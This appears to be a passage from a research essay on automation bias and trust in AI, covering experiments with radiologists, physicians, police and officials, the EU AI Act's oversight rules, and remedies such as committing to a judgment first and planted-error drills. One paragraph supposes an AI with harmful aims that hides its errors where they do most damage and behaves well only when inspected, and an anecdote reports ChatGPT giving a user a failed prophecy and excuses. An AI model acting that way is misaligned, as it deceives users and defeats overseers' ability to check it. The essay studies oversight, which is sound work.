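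Users who said they knew a lot about language models were more likely to keep using ChatGPT after a false answer, while those who said they knew less tended to use it less. The divine-template account predicts the opposite, because people who know least about AI would most need to draw on their idea of God. But the evidence is weak, because the result (*p* = 0.006) narrowly missed the researchers' threshold of 0.005, set to allow for their many comparisons, and several interviewees who rated their knowledge highly could not explain how ChatGPT works.

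Interviewees may misremember what they expected of an AI before it failed. A civil servant said he hadn't expected ChatGPT to be "a hundred per cent right", but he said this after seeing it fail. People who once thought it knew everything might say the same, so researchers need to measure beliefs before people see the AI fail.

### Explanations, apologies and second chances

Trust can return for reasons that have little to do with reliability. Dzindolet and colleagues found in the 2003 studies that people who learned why the automated aid might make mistakes trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. An explanation is useful if it tells people when to expect errors, but it can also make a routine error seem exceptional.

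A believer whose prayer fails has to find a reason or get one from other believers, but a chatbot can explain its own failure. When ChatGPT's prophecy failed, it offered Micky Small excuses, and she kept the next appointment it gave her. Her return fits the divine-template account better than anything in the survey. But she may equally have returned because she hoped to meet the soulmate it had described, and people also give unreliable friends a second chance.

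If people treat chatbots as persons, an apology should help most when it seems sincere and better answers follow. People may forgive a human adviser partly because they expect the adviser to learn. Dietvorst and colleagues list this among several older explanations of algorithm aversion that nobody had properly tested. Users can test whether a chatbot meets that expectation by correcting a mistake and seeing whether its answers improve. In interviews by Zhan and colleagues, four people said that ChatGPT's answers improved after a correction and five said that they did not. All the improvements followed explicit instructions, not just a complaint that the answer was wrong. For one interviewee, a chef, further instructions made the results worse.

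An apology from a chatbot is poor evidence that it will do better, because it can apologize just as easily without improving. Users who regained trust after an apology, before the chatbot's answers had improved, would be responding to it as they would to a person, while users who regained trust only after its answers improved would be treating it more like an instrument. The interviews can't show which of these happened, since they didn't compare people who received an apology with people who didn't.

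Losing trust does not always change what people do. Jones and colleagues found that students followed an adviser they knew to be unreliable.

On the whole, the machine account best explains how people react to forecasting formulas, although people seem to expect a good machine rather than a perfect one. Most ChatGPT users in the survey and interviews seem to have treated it as a useful but faulty product. A few people, such as Small, behave more like believers, but they are too few and too unusual to show that the concept of God explains their behavior.

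### An experiment that could decide

A better test would show everyone the same mistake and vary only who or what they think made it. Researchers could tell one group that their adviser is an AI, another that it is a conventional computer program and a third that it is a person. The adviser would answer nine questions correctly and the tenth wrongly, and participants would learn the right answer each time. They would then get ten more answers, half of them wrong, with no feedback. Researchers could measure how often participants accepted the wrong answers, to see how much more careful the visible mistake had made them, and how often they accepted the right ones, to see whether they had become more suspicious of everything.

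Before the experiment, participants would estimate how many factual questions the adviser would get right. They would also say whether it could know something they had never told anyone, which would help separate belief in its omniscience from a high opinion of its accuracy. Finally, they would predict how a failed prayer would affect their faith, and how a friend's bad advice would affect their trust in the friend. Atheists could answer the prayer question on behalf of an imagined believer.

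After the tenth question, participants would explain the mistake in their own words. Some in each group would have typed the questions themselves, which would give them a chance to blame their wording. Some would receive an apology, some an explanation and some neither. The accounts predict different results:

- If people treat AI as a machine, they should lose about as much trust in the AI as in the program, and an apology should make little difference.
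- If they treat it as a person, they should lose about as much trust in the AI as in the human adviser, and an apology should help both.
- If they treat it as a god, those who think it knows their secrets should excuse the mistake more than people who expect the same factual accuracy but don't credit it with secret knowledge. They should do so even when they did not write the question. Their reactions should also match their predictions about prayer more closely than their predictions about a friend.

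Researchers must compare people who expect the same accuracy from an AI because, as Leila's case shows, anyone who thinks an AI is very accurate has reason to blame themselves first. This comparison would require many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 390 people in each. If one person in 20 believes that an AI could know their secrets, researchers would have to screen about 7,800 people to find 390 who do.

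## Professional overseers: how they are affected and what helps

Most of the people in the experiments so far were ordinary users with little at stake. A radiologist has years of training and is accountable for her conclusions, which should make her harder to mislead. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

### Wrong advice and experienced readers

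In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The table shows the results of both studies by experience:

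| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was wrong | Scans rated clear without AI | Same scans rated clear after a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies. The most experienced readers rated the same share of scans clear with or without the false aneurysms, though each share is based on only 30 readings. Even very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms that the AI got wrong.

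The mammogram results probably exaggerate the danger in a clinic. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. The radiologists also had good reason to trust the system after its first ten suggestions were correct. A system that was right only 70% of the time, as this one was on the later mammograms, would get its first ten right less than 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). And because the radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram, nobody knows how well they would have done alone. Part of the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers may come from correct suggestions that raised their scores.

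In an eye-tracking study in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI. Working alone, they found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but only 39% when they worked with the AI. They apparently took the lack of an AI mark as a sign that there was no cancer.

People who make such mistakes can still do better with AI than without it, if the AI is right often enough. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%, without increasing the share of healthy women who got a false alarm.

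Reverence for AI doesn't seem to be why doctors follow wrong advice. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice from either a supposed AI or a supposed human expert, and it harmed their accuracy about equally. If they had credited AI with exceptional knowledge, the advice attributed to AI should have misled them more.

### Training and responsibility

Doctors who know how language models fail might be better at noticing when one does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the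 physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians who received recommendations without planted errors averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points for reasoning and 18 points for how often the leading diagnosis was right. These gaps are averages over all six cases, but the second group received flawed advice on only three. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the gaps on the flawed cases were twice as large, at about 28 and 37 points.

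So 20 hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice. The training may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group, as Sánchez notes, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial also compared flawed advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so some of the gap comes from the benefit of good advice.

Professionals sometimes accept advice they don't particularly trust. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones on average, but accepted half of the incorrect ones. The researchers suggest that participants may have accepted them because they seemed plausible, saved effort or were hard to verify. They contrast this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists,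 who relied little on AI and mostly on themselves.

Many experts trust AI systems too little. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on algorithm aversion have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Past disappointments may contribute. A senior radiologist who advised on *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* said that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software. A warning that helps a trusting novice could therefore make a distrustful expert's decisions worse by giving her another reason to ignore a system that is usually right.

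Responsibility doesn't clearly push doctors towards more checking either, and a doctor who feels fully responsible for a decision may still have no good way to check the advice behind it. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee family doctors in Germany, most participants regarded the final decision as theirs. One said of an AI's answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." But three participants recalled a case in which an AI's output had nearly swayed them.

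Experiments on government decisions have found less deference. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people in the Netherlands a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants followed it no more often when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In another experiment, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

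These participants were not officials. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with civil servants and again found no special deference to algorithms, but this time they did not find the selective pattern. A national scandal had recently broken over the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, and the researchers think it had made officials more alert to discrimination.

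*'Just like I thought'* provides better evidence that officials follow AI selectively. Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predicting crime, and they trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. This selectivity gives some protection against faulty advice, but not when the fault matches the officer's own prejudice, and it prevents a good system from correcting that prejudice. Believers also tend to find that God shares their opinions. But a believer who thinks God disagrees with her has a reason to change her mind, whereas the officers tended to set aside the system when it disagreed with them.

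### What the law assumes

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many systems for education, asylum and criminal proceedings, as well as safety components of some products. The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, to design it so that overseers can understand its limitations, override its output and stop it. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output.

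*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and until 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law. Systems already on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

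Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias, but they doubt that it will do much about it. The provider has to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but the bias also depends on their motivation and working conditions, which the organisation using the system controls. That organisation has to appoint competent overseers, but the Act doesn't require it to make them aware of the bias. Breaches would also be hard to prove, because a regulator often needs to know what the right decision was to show that an overseer relied too much on an AI.

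Article 14 also rests on the assumption that people who know about the bias can resist it. The Pakistani trial gives reason to doubt this, because its physicians had studied how to evaluate AI output critically, but flawed advice still misled many of them.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each caught half of the false matches and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 75%. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because a resemblance that fools one person is likely to fool the other. EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing and border control where it would be disproportionate.

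In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green argues more broadly that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies require. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, legitimise faulty systems, and let the agencies and companies responsible blame the overseer for failures. Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the proposal.

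A defender of Article 14 can reply that an overseer who catches some errors is better than none, but that depends on what would have happened without the overseer. Suppose officials deciding benefit claims by hand make 60 errors in every 1,000 cases. An algorithm makes 100, and an overseer catches 20 of them, leaving 80. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, the overseer has prevented 20 errors. But if the agency could adopt the algorithm only because it promised to appoint an overseer, errors have risen from 60 to 80. Experiments on accuracy can measure how many errors overseers catch, but not how often their presence gets a bad system approved.

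The Act's text partly addresses Green's criticism. Article 14 is aimed in particular at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, so the overseer is not supposed to make up for a bad system. Besides catching errors, human reviewers can listen to a claimant whose circumstances the algorithm did not account for. But Green is right that a law should not assume overseers are effective. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for applying the Act refer to the latest research on automation bias. If those standards also required companies to measure how many errors their overseers catch, Article 14 would come much closer to what Green wants.

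### When the AI knows more than its overseer

Sánchez suggests that AI helps doctors most when its output is easy to check. In a colonoscopy, software can mark a possible growth on the screen, and the doctor looks at that spot. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when they used such software and 40.4% when they didn't. A diagnosis in fluent prose is much harder to check, because checking it takes nearly as much reasoning as making it. Research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* suggests that people also defer more when checking is harder.

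The problem is worst when the AI can do things that its overseer can't. Suppose a chemist reviews an AI's plans for making new drugs, and she doubts the good plans as often as the bad ones. Unlike the employees who checked invoices, she can't use her doubts to tell which plans are bad, so she has only the opinion of the AI that she started with. That opinion can't help her find individual errors, but it affects whether she uses the AI at all. If she thinks it is right 99% of the time, she will probably approve every plan, and if she thinks it is right 60% of the time, she will probably stop using it. An inflated belief in the AI's knowledge would then affect how she treats every plan.

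The chemist can get a better estimate by having a team of specialists examine a random sample in depth. If they study 300 of 30,000 plans and find no errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are wrong. That still allows for almost 300 bad plans, and whether that is acceptable depends partly on why they are bad. Honest mistakes would be scattered among important and trivial plans. An AI with harmful aims could put its few errors where they would do the most damage, or behave well only when it expected an inspection. To accept the remaining risk, she has to assume that the AI isn't doing either, which is a belief about its intentions rather than its ability.

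A mistaken belief in an AI's goodwill could do the most harm in professional oversight. In experiments by Myers and Everett, people expected an AI to have better motives when it became more intelligent. If overseers reason the same way, they will be quickest to assume good intentions in the most intelligent systems, which they are least able to check.

A person can also be unable to tell that a system performs badly. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. The software warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez explains that doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge a system's accuracy across thousands of patients.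 This example supports Green's argument for institutional oversight, because a hospital can collect data that individual doctors don't have.

Working with AI may also reduce an overseer's skill. In a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, the share of colonoscopies done without AI that found adenomas fell from 28.4% in the three months before their clinics introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, so differences in the patients or the season could explain the drop. If the endoscopists did lose skill, regular use of an AI could leave people less able to correct its mistakes.

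*From model failure to system harm* cites an argument that a clinician's presence provides meaningful oversight only if the clinician has enough knowledge, room to think, authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. Laws can provide the authority and employers can provide time to think, but neither can easily provide the knowledge when the AI is the better expert.

### Committing to a judgment first

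A remedy has to help people tell right output from wrong, since general suspicion would only trade over-reliance for under-reliance.

One popular idea is to have people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 American clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own, and the other gave theirs first. The system then compared the two opinions and commented on each. Clinicians who committed first averaged 75% before they saw the AI's opinion and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first averaged 85%, but the difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance.

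For the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who committed to their own first. Committing first may have made clinicians hold on to their own opinions, which was usually a mistake here because the AI alone scored about 90%. Even so, seeing the AI's opinion afterward improved their scores on these decisions in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. The main reason to commit first is to protect against the AI's errors, but Everett and colleagues did not plant any in its advice, so their trial can't show whether this works. Committing first doesn't stop people from changing their minds, since participants in the population quiz by Colombatto and colleagues also answered first and still switched in most disagreements.

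In the trial, when clinicians entered their three diagnoses first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Clinicians could easily mistake this overlap for confirmation when the AI was partly repeating their own opinions. They can avoid this by recording their diagnoses where the AI can't see them until it has produced its own list.

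### Explanations and displays of uncertainty

Explanations have a poor record with professionals. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians, who made correct diagnoses less often (by 11.3 percentage points) when a systematically biased AI advised them. Explanations in the form of images gave them no significant protection. Explanations also had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* tested explanations and attempts to make radiologists more positive or negative about AI beforehand. The radiologists tended to follow the AI's suggestions, right or wrong, whatever explanation or introduction they had received.

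One reason may be that many explanations are approximations computed after the AI has made its prediction. Sánchez notes that different methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same prediction. Such an explanation can make an answer more convincing without making it easier to check. Explanations should be more useful when they point to something the overseer can verify, such as a spot on a scan or a passage in a contract.

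In comments to Medical Xpress (2023), Dratsch suggested other remedies for automation bias: showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable. His experiment tested none of them. Expressions of uncertainty have reduced ordinary users' reliance on AI in several studies, but they help people rely on the right answers only if the AI is less certain when it is wrong.

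Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and marks 200 as uncertain. If the marked outputs include 80 of the errors, 40% of them are wrong, compared with 2.5% of the rest. An overseer can then check more of the marked outputs and accept more of the others, which reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. But if the marks are unrelated to accuracy, the 200 will include only about 20 errors, and an overseer who checks only those outputs will miss the other 80 or so. A general disclaimer that AI can make mistakes is even less useful, because it amounts to marking all 1,000.

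The system could also hide its suggestion whenever it is uncertain. *From model failure to system harm* mentions a similar strategy that reduces automation bias by withholding some recommendations. In the example, this would hide 80 wrong suggestions and 120 right ones, so it would help only if the overseer could get more than 60% of those cases right on her own.

### Planted errors and accuracy records

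An organisation can test how well its overseers check an AI's output by planting errors in it, and then tell them which ones they missed. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes exercises of this kind. This works even when an overseer knows less than the AI, if someone else can construct a realistic error. It can't test for errors that nobody would recognise.

An organisation needs about 100 planted errors to estimate an overseer's catch rate to within about ten percentage points, which takes 50 working days at two a day. It must also count how many correct outputs she rejects, because she could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. It should also tell her the AI's real error rate, because planted errors make the AI look less accurate than it is. If she reviews 100 outputs a day and the AI makes one real mistake in 1,000, two planted errors a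 day would make it look about 20 times worse. People who saw a forecasting model make mistakes often abandoned it for a less accurate human, and planted errors could have the same effect.

Accuracy records show people where a system is reliable as well as where it isn't. They should be separate for each task, since a high average can hide a serious weakness, as it did for Dana when her otherwise reliable source misread pictures. They also have to be long. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, but a system that is right only 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right. Records cost money because someone has to establish the right answers, and a record can become outdated whenever the company changes the model.

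### Less humanlike and less exalted AI

In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Cheng and Murthy (2026) argue that chatbots seem too much like people because their designers copied messaging apps, down to pauses that resemble thinking. They propose interfaces that draw attention to the data, labour and machinery behind an answer, for instance through animations that show how the model works while the user waits. Another option is to exaggerate the humanlike features until they become uncomfortable. Theirs is one of the few proposals to consider that some users regard language models as divine or as intermediaries to God. However, they have not tested whether their designs change users' beliefs or help them catch errors.

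Freire and colleagues recommend describing AI systems one capacity at a time, based on what each system has demonstrated. "It reads chest X-rays about as well as a radiologist but has not been tested on children" is more useful to an overseer than "superhuman" or "just autocomplete". Such descriptions are easy to write and shouldn't make people reject good output, because they cover strengths as well as weaknesses. However, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a warning banner lowered trust in a flattering chatbot without reliably reducing its influence, so changing how people describe an AI may not change how they use its answers.

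The evidence on these remedies is uneven:

| Remedy | Accepting wrong output | Rejecting correct output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing first | Not measured by Everett and colleagues | May increase when the AI is better than the person | About one extra minute per case |
| Explanations | No significant protection for 457 clinicians | Depends on whether the explanation can be checked | Reading time, and more convincing errors |
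| Uncertainty displays | Lower reliance in several studies of ordinary users | Should fall if the AI's uncertainty tracks its errors | Less attention to confident errors |
| Planted errors with feedback | Should fall as people learn what they miss | May rise if people come to think the AI is worse than it is | Staff time, and the risk that a planted error escapes |
| Accuracy records by task | Should fall on weak tasks | Should fall on strong tasks | Finding the right answers and updating the record |
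| Less humanlike or exalted presentation | Not measured by So and colleagues | Not measured by So and colleagues | Possibly a less convenient interface |

None of these studies of professionals shows that a remedy reduces over-reliance without increasing under-reliance. Uncertainty displays and accuracy records are the most promising remedies, because both can show people when to trust an AI more and when to trust it less.

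None of the studies tested a remedy for godlike attribution itself. To test one, researchers would need to ask overseers beforehand how much they think the AI knows and whether it means well, then see whether the remedy changes those beliefs and the number of errors they catch. Displaying the AI's uncertainty might work surprisingly well on someone who thinks it knows everything, since she would also have to believe its warnings that an answer may be wrong.
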